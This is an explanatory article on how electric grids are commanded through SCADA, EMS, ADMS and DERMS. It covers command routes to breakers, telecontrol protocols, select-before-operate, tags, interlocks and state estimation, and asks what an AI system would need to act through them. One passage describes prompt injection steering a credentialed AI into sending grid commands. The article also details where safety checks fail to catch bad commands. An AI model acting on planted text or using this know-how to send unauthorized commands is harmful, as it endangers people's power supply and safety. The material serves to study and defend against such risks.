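# SCADA, energy management systems and DERMS: how electric grids are commanded, and what an AI system would need to act through them

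## The control systems, the equipment they command and the people who use them

An electric grid is the network of generators, power lines, transformers and customer equipment that produces electricity and delivers it to users. Operators run the grid from control rooms, with software that gathers measurements from remote sites and sends commands back to them. The oldest kind is supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which lets an operator monitor and switch distant equipment. Energy management systems (EMS) add the programs that run generation and transmission, advanced distribution management systems (ADMS) do similar work for local networks, and distributed energy resource management systems (DERMS) manage small solar plants, batteries and flexible loads. This software and the devices it controls make up the actuation layer, which turns decisions into physical changes on the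 grid. An AI system that acts on the grid, rather than only advising operators, has to send its decisions through this layer.

Grid operators have little slack because they must supply power at the moment of demand, at the right voltage and frequency, through an enormous system. *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025) counts more than 12,500 utility-scale generators in the US portion alone, connected to customers by roughly half a million miles of transmission line and 5.5 million miles of distribution line. Thousands of public and private organizations own and operate parts of the system.

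### Transmission, distribution and their operators

Transmission lines carry bulk power at high voltage over long distances, from large power stations to substations near where it is used. Transformers there lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the power to homes and businesses. The medium-voltage part of a distribution network typically operates at less than 35 kilovolts, and the low-voltage lines to customers operate below that (Mendoza, 2025, *Advance Distribution Management System (ADMS)*).

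Several organisations share the work of running the grid. In much of the United States, an independent system operator (ISO) or regional transmission organization (RTO) directs the transmission network and usually runs the wholesale electricity market. *Power System Control Centers* (Wu, Moslehi and Bose, 2005) describes two tiers of control centre. The system operator's is in the upper tier, and those of the transmission companies, generating companies and suppliers that serve customers are in the lower. Much of the hands-on switching happens in the lower tier. Staff in local transmission control rooms use SCADA to operate breakers and switches, partly to make sections of the network safe for the electricians working on them, according to a 2017 article in the magazine *IEEE Potentials*.

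A utility usually runs the distribution network, maintaining the local wires and restoring supply when they fail. Plant owners run the generators. Aggregators, a newer kind of company, sign up devices belonging to many small customers and operate them as a block. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *What are Distributed Energy Resources?*, Order 2222 of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale power markets, let aggregators compete in all the regional wholesale markets for the first time.

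As a result, a command often passes from one party to another on its way to the equipment. When a system operator calculates that a power station should produce more, its request reaches the station's own control system as a new target. A command to a home solar battery may pass through a utility, an aggregator and the battery's manufacturer. More than one party can therefore usually command the same piece of equipment.

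### What an operator can command

Most grid commands either change the position of a piece of equipment or give a local controller a new setpoint. A setpoint is a target value, in megawatts or volts for example, that the controller then holds.

Circuit breakers, the most consequential equipment in the first group, can interrupt the current in a line, including the very large current of a short circuit. Switches are simpler, and many can only isolate a section that a breaker has already disconnected, so the order of operations matters greatly in a substation. Transformers have taps, which are contacts that change the ratio between the windings to raise or lower the voltage by a small step. Capacitor banks raise the voltage near them when an operator connects them, and reactors lower it. The transmission control rooms in the *IEEE Potentials* article use capacitor banks to keep voltage within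 10% of its nominal value.

Generators and inverters both take setpoints for power and voltage. Inverters are the power electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Cohn and colleagues point out that physics largely determines how a spinning turbine responds to a disturbance, whereas engineers can program an inverter to respond in several ways. An operator can cap a solar farm's output, start a battery charging, or change how an inverter reacts when the voltage drifts.

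Flexible loads, the last group, are water heaters, thermostats and car chargers whose consumption can shift by minutes or hours with little inconvenience. Mendoza describes a project that uses an ADMS and a DERMS to control up to 1.4 megawatts of such loads, along with rooftop solar and home batteries. A large power station, by comparison, produces hundreds of megawatts. Devices this small matter to the wider grid only when somebody can command a great many of them together, and software that can do this deserves as much attention as the software that operates a large breaker.

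### SCADA, EMS, ADMS and DERMS

A SCADA system has a control server in the control centre, communication links, and equipment at each remote site, as described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At a substation, the link ends in a remote terminal unit (RTU), which sends measurements to the control centre and carries out the commands it receives. Modern substations also contain intelligent electronic devices (IEDs), digital units that measure and operate individual pieces of equipment. Messages travel in a telecontrol protocol, a format that both ends share. Switching commands often follow a two-step routine called select-before-operate.

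A protection relay is an IED that measures the network at its own location and trips a breaker when it detects a fault, without waiting for the control centre. It works even if the communication link is down or no operator is watching. It will also act on incorrect settings if someone has entered them.

SCADA alone shows operators the meter readings and transmits their commands. An EMS adds a model of the network. Wu and colleagues use the term EMS only for control centres that combine generation control with state estimation and programs that use its results. State estimation turns imperfect measurements into a consistent picture of the network. One program that uses this picture takes a list of possible failures, such as the loss of a line or a generator, and calculates whether each would overload anything else. Automatic generation control (AGC), another part of the EMS, adjusts generators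 to keep supply and demand in balance.

An ADMS is the corresponding software for medium- and low-voltage networks, but sources disagree about what it includes. Mendoza presents it as SCADA joined with a distribution management system, an outage management system and a geographical map of the network. *ADMS State of the Industry and Gap Analysis* (Agalgaonkar, Marinovici and colleagues, 2016) counts DERMS as one of its components. NRECA, the US association of electric cooperatives, defines ADMS in *Surveillance Evolution into Advanced Distribution Managment System* (2023) as SCADA, distribution management and outage management in a single product, and treats DERMS as an emerging technology often discussed alongside it. A utility that buys an ADMS therefore may not get the ability to command its customers' batteries. From here on, ADMS means the software that operates the network, and DERMS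 means the software that operates the resources connected to it.

Distributed energy resources (DERs) are small generators, batteries or controllable loads on the distribution network. A DERMS monitors them and sends them limits or setpoints, often in groups. IEEE's functional specification for DERMS (2021) makes aggregation the key requirement, because grid operators can get little use from large numbers of DERs that they have to handle one by one. Vendors also distinguish between grid DERMS and edge DERMS. A grid DERMS, as described in pv magazine's *Distributed energy resource management enables a new paradigm for grid operators* (2025), is tightly connected to the utility's own control systems and manages larger DERs directly. It often reaches the devices on customers' premises through a separate edge DERMS, which adds another piece of software between the control room and the equipment.

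### How fast each loop runs

The systems differ as much in speed as in what they control. In the table, the values for dispatch and day-ahead scheduling follow Wu and colleagues, and the rest are typical orders of magnitude that vary between operators.

| Loop | What it does | What releases the command | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Trips a breaker on a fault | The relay, on site | Milliseconds |
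| AGC | Raises or lowers generator output | EMS software | Every few seconds |
| Real-time dispatch | Sets new output levels at least cost | Dispatch or market software, under an operator's supervision | About every 5 minutes |
| Planned switching | Takes equipment out of service and returns it | A person, following a written plan | Hours, often prepared days ahead |
| Day-ahead scheduling | Decides which generators will run tomorrow | Market or scheduling software, under an operator's supervision | Once a day, by the hour |

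SCADA typically refreshes its measurements every two seconds, so the control centre works from slightly old data. The delay hardly matters to a dispatcher, but it is too long for responding to a short circuit, and utilities therefore leave faults to relays on site. NIST notes more generally that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of some processes reliably, which leaves automatic controllers as the only option.

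The faster rows of the table also show that a grid already runs partly without a person approving each command. Engineers distinguish advisory operation, in which a person releases each command, from closed-loop operation, in which software does. Relays and AGC have worked in a closed loop for decades. They are tolerable because each does a narrow job by rules that engineers can write down and test. A proposal to let an AI system "control the grid" is too vague to assess unless it specifies which row of the table it covers. A person has hours to find mistakes in a program's suggested switching plan for tomorrow, but no time to find them when a program adjusts generators every few seconds.

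### From analogue dispatch to DERMS

Power companies controlled equipment at a distance long before they had digital computers. *Convergence in the Control Room*, a trade article, traces the roots of power control to the 1920s. By the 1950s, according to Wu and colleagues, operators were collecting power-station outputs and the flows between companies over analogue links, and using analogue computers to hold the grid's frequency steady and divide generation among power stations at low cost. Digital computers and remote terminal units (RTUs) arrived in the 1960s. Control centres could then collect voltages and breaker positions from their substations, raise or lower a distant generator's output, and open or close a breaker by digital command.

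On 9 November 1965, a protective relay near Niagara Falls tripped unexpectedly, and the failures that followed blacked out 30 million customers in eight US states and Ontario, by Cohn and colleagues' count. The commission that investigated the blackout recommended that utilities use digital computers much more, and in particular that control centres get a quick way to check how close the network was to its limits. Bruce Wollenberg, an engineer who began work on such systems in 1966, told Cohn and colleagues that "the business went way up after that blackout".

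The recommendation was hard to carry out. To check a network's limits, a computer has to solve equations that relate the voltage at every location to the flows between them, and solve them again for every failure the operator worries about. For a network of 25,000 locations, the matrix for these equations has 625 million entries, more than a 1960s computer could handle. But most locations connect directly to only a few others, so nearly all the entries are zero (99.986% in one example from Cohn and colleagues). In 1967 William Tinney, an engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the north-western United States, published a method that skips the zeros. Real-time studies of large networks became practical, and in the 1970s state estimation and the analysis of possible failures joined generation control in what the industry came to call the EMS. US utilities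 completed the change from analogue to digital by the mid-1980s.

Control systems came to distribution later and more slowly than to transmission. SCADA spread to distribution substations and feeders in the late 1980s. According to Mendoza, funding from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 helped start the adoption of ADMS. DERMS dates from the 2010s. The Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric finished a pilot in San Jose in 2019 that connected two aggregators' platforms and included up to 150 residential and 10 commercial customers with solar panels and storage, according to GridWise's *Distributed Energy Resource Management Systems*. Operators of DERMS have had about a decade to learn how their software goes wrong, compared with half a century for transmission operators.

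### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Security specialists group all of this under operational technology (OT), which NIST defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A substation's RTU is OT, while the same utility's office computers are information technology (IT). An OT failure can be more serious than an office computer crash because it can cut off people's power or injure them.

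The usual way to map an organisation's OT is the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published jointly with eight other agencies, uses these levels:

- Level 0: field devices, meaning sensors and actuators. On a grid this is where the breakers are.
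- Level 1: local controllers, among them RTUs.
- Level 2: local supervision, where CISA puts SCADA systems and the screens that operators use.
- Level 3: supervision and support across a site or region, including the databases that store past measurements.
- Levels 4 and 5: the enterprise and business networks.

This scheme fits a grid only loosely. CISA describes Level 2 as overseeing an individual process or production line, but a utility's SCADA system may cover half a state. An EMS could reasonably go at Level 2 or Level 3. DERMS fits even less well, since a utility can run the software in the cloud, as GridWise notes.

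The levels are useful for describing which machines may exchange messages. NIST recommends that firewalls permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a device at Level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. In a utility that follows this advice, a program on the office network has no direct path to a breaker, however capable it is. The levels therefore give a rough first measure of an AI system's reach. CISA expects to find large language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5.

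### Erroneous and unauthorized commands

A command is erroneous if it comes from a permitted source but is wrong for the current state of the grid, and unauthorized if it comes from a person or program not permitted to send it.

An erroneous command is different from an unauthorized one. If one of two parallel lines is out for repair and a dispatcher who has missed this opens the breaker on the other, the command is erroneous, even though the dispatcher is authorized to operate that breaker. If an intruder in the utility's network opens the same breaker on a night when demand is low, both lines are in service and there is power to spare, the command is unauthorized, even though nothing overloads and nobody loses supply.

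An intruder's command and a dispatcher's mistaken one could be identical bit for bit. Checking the sender would stop the intruder but let the dispatcher's mistake through. Checking the command against a model of the network would catch the mistake but wouldn't identify the intruder. Utilities need both checks, because a strong one doesn't make up for a weak one.

The relay that tripped in 1965 belongs with the erroneous commands, although it carried out a setting rather than a command. Its limit was too low for the line it protected, as a retrospective in Indiana Connection, a regional magazine, explains. It tripped when demand rose at dusk. Password protection would not have prevented this, because no intruder was involved.

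An AI system could send either kind of command. If a utility gives the system valid credentials and it misjudges the network, it could send an erroneous command, to which defences against intruders do not apply. Prompt injection, which CISA lists among the risks specific to AI, is a harder case. An outsider steers the system by planting text in material it reads. The resulting command carries the credentials of a permitted program, although the person who caused it had no permission.

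## How a switching command travels from the control room to a breaker

Before a crew repairs a transmission line, a dispatcher has to take it out of service by opening the circuit breaker at each end. The two breakers are usually in different substations, and each needs a separate command. A command goes from the dispatcher's screen through the SCADA server and a communications computer to the substation, where equipment energises the coil that trips the breaker. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) models this route for a control centre with seven substations, and its model also uses the route for commands to switches and transformer taps. Several checks along the route each catch a particular kind of mistake.

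### From the display to the trip coil

The dispatcher works from a one-line diagram, a drawing of the substation in which a single line stands for all three phases of a circuit. Clicking on the breaker brings up a box with the available operations, open and close. The software then checks whether the dispatcher is allowed to operate that breaker and whether anything is blocking it. *Controlling Devices*, an operating procedure for transformer taps, describes a similar sequence. A flashing X warns the operator that another control is blocking the one they want. After the operator chooses to raise or lower the tap, the system checks that nothing prevents the operation. It sends the command to the substation only when the operator presses Execute.

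The request goes to the SCADA server, whose database links each symbol on the screen to a specific point in a substation. The server passes the request to the front-end processor, the computer that exchanges messages with all the substations. In IEEE's *Standard for SCADA and Automation Systems* (2008), the front end collects data from RTUs, converts between protocols and carries out security checks. The command then travels over a communications link, which may be the utility's own fibre, a microwave radio path or a leased circuit.

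The command's path through the substation depends on the age of the equipment. In an older substation, wires run from the RTU to the breaker's control circuit. The RTU's output card energises a small interposing relay, whose contacts complete the circuit to the trip coil, as the trade article *Supervisory Control* describes. In a newer substation, the RTU passes the command to an IED, which completes the circuit itself. The RTU may then be little more than a gateway between the control centre and the IEDs. ElectraNet, which runs South Australia's transmission network, requires two such gateways in each substation for higher availability (*Substation Automation System*, 2024).

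The trip coil is an electromagnet that releases a latch. In most designs a charged spring then pulls the breaker's contacts apart, and the breaker puts out the arc that forms between them. The command therefore only has to trigger the mechanism, which already stores the energy needed to open the contacts.

The breaker's new status returns by the same route. Small auxiliary contacts, linked mechanically to the breaker, open and close as it moves, and the RTU or IED reads them. Many substations read a pair of contacts, one for each position, which IEEE calls double-point status. Of the four possible combinations, one means open, one means closed, and the other two mean that the breaker is still moving or that the reading is faulty. When the new status reaches the control centre, the symbol on the dispatcher's screen changes.

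### How long the steps take

Standards mostly set times for sections of this route and rarely for each computer on it. An IEEE standard gives two seconds as a typical time to execute an operator's command to a breaker. Its figures record an industry consensus for transmission networks in 2007, and IEEE has since made it inactive because nobody revised it within ten years. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) sets binding figures in its *Power System Data Communication Standard* (2023), which requires companies that relay AEMO's commands to get them to the remote equipment within two seconds.

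Times inside the substation are shorter. The international standard IEC 61850-5 allows 500 milliseconds for an operator's command, according to *Enabling Hard Service Guarantees in Software-Defined Smart Grid Infrastructures* (2018), and 3 milliseconds for a protection trip, according to *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026). In a laboratory substation described in *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025), a breaker operated about 6 milliseconds after the trip message arrived. That was a protection message, but an operator's command ends in the same kind of circuit.

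| Stretch of the route | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre to the remote equipment | At most 2 seconds | AEMO |
| Interlock test | Typically 1 second | IEEE |
| Operator's command within the substation | At most 500 milliseconds | IEC 61850-5 |
| Arrival of a trip message to operation of the breaker | About 6 milliseconds | The 2025 laboratory testbed |
| New breaker status available to the control centre | At most 3 seconds | AEMO |
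| New transmission measurements available to the control centre | At most 14 seconds | AEMO |

The rows come from different systems and partly overlap, so they don't add up to a total. They also exclude the time the dispatcher takes to select and confirm the command, which varies, and the few hundredths of a second a transmission breaker typically needs to interrupt the current. *SDN-Based Dynamic Cybersecurity Framework of IEC-61850 Communications in Smart Grid* (2023) measured about 23 milliseconds for a complete protection path in a laboratory, not counting the breaker's mechanical movement. That is roughly a hundredth of the two seconds that AEMO allows for a command.

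The last two rows matter most to a dispatcher. Both give maximum times, so the report that a breaker has opened can arrive almost immediately while the new flows on the neighbouring lines take the full 14 seconds. For nearly that long, the screen can show the breaker as open alongside out-of-date line loadings.

### What the telecontrol protocols carry

Two common telecontrol protocols are DNP3, which IEEE has standardised, and IEC 60870-5-104, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both carry status (breaker positions and alarms) and measurements (voltages, currents and power flows) up from the substation, and on/off commands and setpoints down to it.

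*sSCADA* (2012) divides the commands sent from a control centre more finely. Some switch a single device on or off. Others tell regulating equipment to raise or lower, as when an operator moves a transformer's taps one step at a time. A control centre can also send a series of related commands, or run an automatic loop that keeps sending them. ElectraNet's list of remote controls includes some that move no equipment, such as arming an automatic scheme or switching a protection relay to another group of settings. These deserve as much care as a breaker command because they change what the substation will later do without an operator.

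The protocols also carry housekeeping messages. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *EN 60870-5-5* (1995), the IEC 60870-5 family lets a control centre ask a station for all its current values, set its clock, load parameters and transfer files. A device doesn't have to support everything in its protocol. *Ethernet Interface*, a manual for one device that uses IEC 60870-5-104, marks the commands for interrogation and clock setting as supported, but not time-tagged setpoint commands. Working out what a program could do to a piece of equipment therefore requires checking that equipment's own list of supported commands as well as which protocol it uses.

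IEC 61850 is broader than the other two. It grew out of automation inside substations and describes the equipment as well as the messages, so a breaker appears as an object with a position and a defined way of changing it. According to *IEC 61850 Control Model*, part of the documentation for the SCADA product WinCC OA, a program can't move a switch on a protection device just by writing a new value for its position. It has to use a control service, which either operates the device directly or requires the program to select it first. IEC 61850 also includes a fast message called GOOSE, which IEDs use to exchange statuses and trip signals with one another.

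The 2018 paper *Enabling Hard Service Guarantees in Software-Defined Smart Grid Infrastructures* predicted that IEC 61850 would become the dominant protocol throughout transmission, although IEC 60870 was still widely used for central control. The change has been slower in at least one network, ElectraNet's, where the 2024 requirements make DNP3 the default even between devices within a substation and allow IEC 61850 as an exception for particular sites.

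A command may change protocol more than once. AEMO requires network companies to use another protocol, ICCP, for traffic between their facilities and its own centres, so an instruction from AEMO could leave in ICCP, continue to the substation in DNP3 and reach the IED in IEC 61850. Each conversion relies on a table that matches a breaker's name in one system to its name in the next, and an error in the table can send a valid command to the wrong breaker. The main defence is testing a new breaker from the control room before it enters service. *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning*, a use case on the US government's smart-grid site, describes such a procedure.

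*Power Network SCADA Quantum Communications* (2026) describes a typical IEC 60870-5-104 exchange, in which a control centre sends a request and the substation returns a matching reply. The reply means only that the substation equipment has accepted the command, and the breaker may not have moved. Authentication is needed to establish that the command came from the control centre.

### Select-before-operate

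Select-before-operate splits the command in two. The control centre first sends a message that selects the breaker and the operation. The RTU or IED checks that it has the selected point and can operate it, then replies. If the reply matches what the control centre sent, the control centre sends a second message to carry out the operation. This catches messages altered by noise on the link, messages that name a point the device doesn't have, and devices that aren't ready to operate.

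The selection lapses if the second message doesn't arrive within a time-out, which IEEE defines as the longest that a device will wait for it. The operator then has to start again, and a second message that arrives late has no effect. Without a time-out, a message delayed by a stalled link could open the breaker minutes later, when the dispatcher has given up and a colleague has begun other switching nearby.

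In DNP3, the second message must also be the next request the device receives after the first, according to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), the documentation for another SCADA product. An RTU can run only one such sequence at a time. AVEVA's software stops collecting data from the RTU while a selection is pending, so its time-out must match the RTU's.

Selection can also keep two operators from commanding one device at once. *D90 Plus Line Distance Protection System* describes an IED in which selecting a device locks out every other client, and nobody can select the device while an operation is in progress. ElectraNet could use a lockout like this, because it wants control to be available from the control centre and the substation's own screen at the same time.

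The two steps on the operator's screen are separate from the two messages on the link. IEEE requires at least two steps on a substation's screen. The operator selects a device, sees which one the system has selected, and then executes or cancels. IEEE doesn't require the same sequence to continue down to the equipment, but ElectraNet requires it both on the screen and down to the equipment. The steps on the screen guard against human slips, and ElectraNet lists a stray mouse click, an accidental touch and somebody leaning on the controls.

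Neither sequence helps when the dispatcher is confident and wrong. A person who believes that line 2 is awaiting repair will select line 2, see line 2 highlighted and press Execute. The sequences help even less when a program sends both messages by itself. They still test the link and the equipment, but nobody takes a second look at the choice. IEEE's typical values already reflect this difference. They list select-before-operate for an operator's command to a single breaker, but no such sequence for generation dispatch or for the automatic switching that isolates a faulty section, both of which may command several points at once.

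### Areas of responsibility, tags and the local/remote switch

Large control rooms commonly divide the network into areas of responsibility and assign each area to a desk or a login. If the dispatcher for the north tries to open a breaker in the south, the software blocks the command. This helps when equipment in two regions has similar names, but it doesn't stop a dispatcher from opening the wrong breaker within their own area. IEEE also calls for a log that identifies who performed each control action from a substation's screen. The log doesn't prevent mistakes, but it lets investigators determine which operator made them.

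Once the line is out of service and the crew is on its way, the most dangerous command is to re-energize the line. Utilities guard against this with tags. They have long hung physical tags on the handles of equipment that nobody may operate, and the electronic version is a marker on the breaker's symbol. IEEE distinguishes tags that only give information from tags that inhibit control. A tag that inhibits control blocks any command to close the breaker, even if the dispatcher on the next shift doesn't know about the repair.

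A tag protects only the equipment that somebody has tagged, and only in a system that enforces it. IEEE lets the designer decide whether a tag placed at the substation also appears in the control centre's SCADA. If it doesn't, the dispatcher may not know about it. A tag also doesn't cover other equipment that has become important because of the repair. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, a tag on the line under repair would stop anyone from energising it, but the breaker on the other line has no tag, and opening that breaker would cut the supply.

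The local/remote switch protects people working at the equipment. A technician turns it to local to block commands from the control centre, so that a dispatcher who doesn't know about the work can't operate the breaker during a test. *C60 Breaker Protection System*, the manual for a breaker-control IED, lists this switch alongside select-before-operate and a means of blocking open and close commands. If the technician forgets to turn it back, the control centre can't operate the breaker remotely until somebody notices.

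### Interlocks and the synchronism check

An interlock checks the other equipment in the substation, whereas the checks described so far concern who may operate a device and whether the device is ready. ElectraNet puts this logic in the gateway, which tests every remote command against the state of the switchgear before passing it on. Commands from the control centre and from the substation's own screen go through the same test.

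National Grid's *Substation Interlocking Schemes* (2018), a specification for equipment connected to the transmission system in England and Wales, lists the mistakes that an interlocking scheme must prevent. Several involve disconnectors, which are switches that can't interrupt a load current. Opening one under load would create an arc that it couldn't put out, so the interlock requires the breaker to open first. The interlock must also prevent anyone from closing an earthing switch, which grounds a circuit to protect people working on it, while the circuit is live. Another rule covers the order of operations for moving a circuit between busbars, the conductors that join the circuits in a substation, without interrupting its supply.

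All this matters a great deal when the dispatcher isolates and earths the line after the breaker opens, but little for the opening itself. A breaker can interrupt any load, so most of the mistakes on National Grid's list can't arise when somebody opens one.

Interlocks depend on correct information about switch positions. ElectraNet requires the logic to fail safe when an input is faulty or missing, which in practice usually means refusing the operation. A faulty contact can therefore block a harmless command, so the schemes have overrides. National Grid wants these to be lockable and expects them to be purpose-built, so that nobody needs to improvise one. During an override, the interlock no longer blocks unsafe operations, and a person has to judge whether the operation is safe.

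The synchronism check applies only to closing. When the dispatcher closes the breakers again after the repair, the second one joins two energised parts of the network. The voltages on its two sides must be nearly equal in size and frequency, and nearly in step. If both sides have voltage V and are out of step by an angle δ, the voltage across the open contacts is 2V sin(δ/2), which is zero when the sides are in step, V at 60 degrees and 2V at 180 degrees. Closing with a large difference sends a surge of current through the breaker and can damage nearby generators. The synchronism-check device compares the two sides and blocks closing if any difference exceeds its setting. ElectraNet assigns this check to protection and special-control IEDs, which sit close to the breaker and measure continuously, while the control centre's readings may be seconds old.

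### Limits on setpoints

Unlike a command to open a breaker, a setpoint includes a number, which an operator can mistype. SCADA software and local controllers can therefore hold a minimum and maximum permitted value for each setpoint. If a battery can deliver at most 100 megawatts and the operator means to request 50, the system rejects a mistyped 500 but accepts a mistyped 90, because 90 is within the battery's limit.

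A range limit thus describes what the equipment can do. Somebody usually sets it when the equipment enters service, and it stays the same even when the local lines are nearly full. Some controllers also limit how fast a value may change. A large wrong step then happens gradually, which gives an operator time to notice, but the wrong target stays in effect until somebody corrects it.

### When the expected status does not return

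After sending the command, the SCADA system waits for the breaker's status to change. If the change doesn't arrive within a set time, the system raises an alarm. The cause may be a broken trip coil, a jammed mechanism, a switch left in local mode or a failed link. AVEVA recommends that screens show one marker while a command is pending and another when it has failed, so that operators don't mistake a sent command for a completed one.

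The alarm can also expose a wrong entry in a conversion table. If the dispatcher commands breaker A to open and breaker B opens instead, A's status fails to change and B's changes without a command. Both signs appear only after B has opened. This kind of alarm does not occur when the dispatcher chooses the wrong breaker, because that breaker opens as commanded.

A dispatcher, or a program that reads the same data, can receive a status value marked as good that nobody has recently confirmed. AEMO requires each value to carry a quality flag, which shows whether communication has failed for 30 seconds or more and whether somebody has overridden the value by hand. But some equipment installed before September 2022 can't produce these flags, and AEMO tells the data provider to set the flag for that equipment permanently to good. An unchanged status also need not be sent again for up to five minutes.

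### An overload that every check lets through

Suppose the line that needs repair runs beside an identical one, and each can carry 600 megawatts. When planners approved the repair, they expected each line to be carrying 250 megawatts at this hour, so the second could have taken all 500. But the day is hotter than forecast, and each line is carrying 400. If the power has no other path, opening the first line puts about 800 megawatts on the second, a third more than its limit.

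The command would normally go through. The dispatcher has the right breaker in the right area, the breaker has no tag, and its switch is set to remote. The interlocks allow a breaker to interrupt load, and the synchronism check does not apply to opening. Within seconds the symbol on the screen changes and the system records a success. The flow on the second line may take several more seconds to appear.

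Interlocks come closest to testing the network, but they fall well short of doing so. ABB's *Interlocking* (1996) gives them two possible purposes, to prevent dangerous or damaging operation of switchgear and to restrict a substation's layout for operational reasons, for example by allowing no more than two transformers in parallel. Its scheme covers only the first purpose and considers only the positions of other switching devices. Even an interlock of the second kind would be a fixed rule about one substation. The overload in the example depends on the flows across the network at that moment, and the overloaded line may end in a substation that the command never reaches.

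Calculating those flows requires a model of the whole network, which the EMS has but the substation gateway doesn't. Utilities therefore study planned switching beforehand, and a release check could do the same for a command an AI system proposes. A command travels from the display to the trip coil in the same way whether or not anyone has done the study.

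## How an energy management system adjusts generation

The EMS model that could have revealed that overload also helps set each power station's output. Every few minutes, programs estimate the state of the network, test it against possible failures and calculate the cheapest safe output for each station. AGC corrects those outputs between runs.

These programs don't always run in the same control room. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes AGC and market software as tools of the balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply to demand in one area. It describes state estimation and contingency analysis as tools of transmission operators and of the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region. Cassiadoro and colleagues found little connection between the tools, so staff have to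 look at each one's output separately and draw their own conclusions.

### From raw readings to a consistent estimate

SCADA systems read their measurements one after another. A full round typically takes two to six seconds, according to *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's transmission grids. Because the readings come from slightly different moments and every meter has some error, the measured power entering a substation may not equal the measured power leaving it.

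State estimation looks for the set of voltages that fits all the readings best. The usual method, weighted least squares, minimises

J(x) = Σ [zᵢ − hᵢ(x)]² / σᵢ²

Here x stands for the unknown voltages and their phase angles, zᵢ is the reading from meter i, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if x is right, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out. The meters read 300 MW in, and 180 and 129 MW out, so the readings show 9 MW more leaving than entering. If the three meters are equally accurate and losses are negligible, the best fit adjusts each reading by 3 MW, giving 303 MW in and 177 and 126 MW out. With a typical error of 5 MW per meter, J is about 1.1, which is consistent with ordinary meter error.

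Now the 129 MW meter fails and reads 30. J jumps to 108, when working meters would push it above about 3.8 only one time in twenty. The program knows that something is wrong but can't tell what, because the best fit now misses all three readings by the same 30 MW. A fourth meter at the far end of the same line, reading 130 MW, settles the matter. The best fit then misses the four readings by 16, 16, 58 and 42 MW, and the largest miss belongs to the faulty meter. The program discards that reading and solves again. (Real estimators first scale each miss by the size they would expect for that meter.)

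This kind of bad-data detection relies on inconsistencies between readings. If many readings freeze at the same moment, they can remain consistent with each other while the grid changes. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarises a 2022 case in which a software problem let a state estimator keep solving with power readings that had stopped updating. This produced a "questionable solution", which was also used in contingency analysis.

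Other programs use an estimate without anyone approving it first. The estimate sends no commands by itself, but a mistake in it carries over into every calculation based on it.

### Contingency analysis and the N-1 rule

The N-1 rule requires the network to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. To test this, contingency analysis starts from the latest estimate, removes one element from the model, and recalculates the flows and voltages. It then restores that element and repeats the process for the next one on its list.

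In the earlier example of two parallel lines, contingency analysis would have reported a violation of the N-1 rule before the dispatcher acted, because losing either line would overload the other. But the warning would have appeared on a different display from the breaker command, and an ordinary SCADA system would not have used it to block the command. The dispatcher would have had to notice the warning and connect it with the planned switching. Even a correct warning may not reach anyone, as in the 2003 blackout, when a utility's alarm software had failed.

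The analysis runs automatically, but a human operator normally decides how to respond to the results. The operator may ask for a different pattern of generation, switch equipment, or postpone a repair. In many control rooms, the operator also decides which limits from the analysis to send to the dispatch software.

When state estimation stops, contingency analysis stops with it. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes a 37-minute failure. Operators could still see the grid through SCADA, switch equipment and cut off load, but they could no longer calculate for themselves what the next failure on the grid would do. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes another case, in which the operator asked its reliability coordinator to watch for contingencies and used a simpler backup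 method in the meantime.

The backup method uses line outage distribution factors, which give the share of a lost line's flow that moves to each remaining line. The new flow on a line is its old flow plus that share of the lost line's flow. The two parallel lines carried 400 MW each and the power had no other path, so the share is 1 and the remaining line would carry 400 + 1 × 400 = 800 MW. The factors are quick to apply, but they ignore voltage and become wrong when the layout of the network changes.

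### Economic dispatch with network limits

Economic dispatch chooses the output Pᵢ of each running generator to minimise the total cost, Σ cᵢPᵢ, where cᵢ is the generator's cost per megawatt-hour. The outputs must add up to demand plus losses. Each generator's output must stay between its minimum and maximum and can change only at a limited rate. The flow on each line must stay within its rating, now and after any single failure on the contingency list.

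Suppose a city needs 900 MW. A distant power station can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour over lines that can safely carry 700 MW, and a station in the city can supply it at $50. The cheapest way to meet the demand within that limit is to take 700 MW from the distant station and 200 MW from the local one. Without the line limit, the distant station would supply all 900 MW if it were large enough.

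The software typically sends the new output levels to the power stations without waiting for a person to approve each one. An operator supervises the results and can block or change them if they act in time. AGC then makes its corrections starting from these levels.

### Exchanging data and setpoints over ICCP

To adjust generation, a balancing authority needs data from others as well as its own measurements, because it must know the flows on lines that end in a neighbour's area. Its setpoints may also have to pass through another company's control centre to reach a generator. Control centres exchange these measurements and setpoints through the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP), which the IEC publishes as TASE.2.

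Under ICCP, each pair of control centres agrees in advance on a bilateral table listing the values that one may read from the other, and any setpoints or switching commands it may send. A centre with permission to read the flow on a neighbour's line can't operate the breaker at the end of that line unless the table allows that too. The centres send values at fixed intervals or when the values change, and can attach a time and a quality code.

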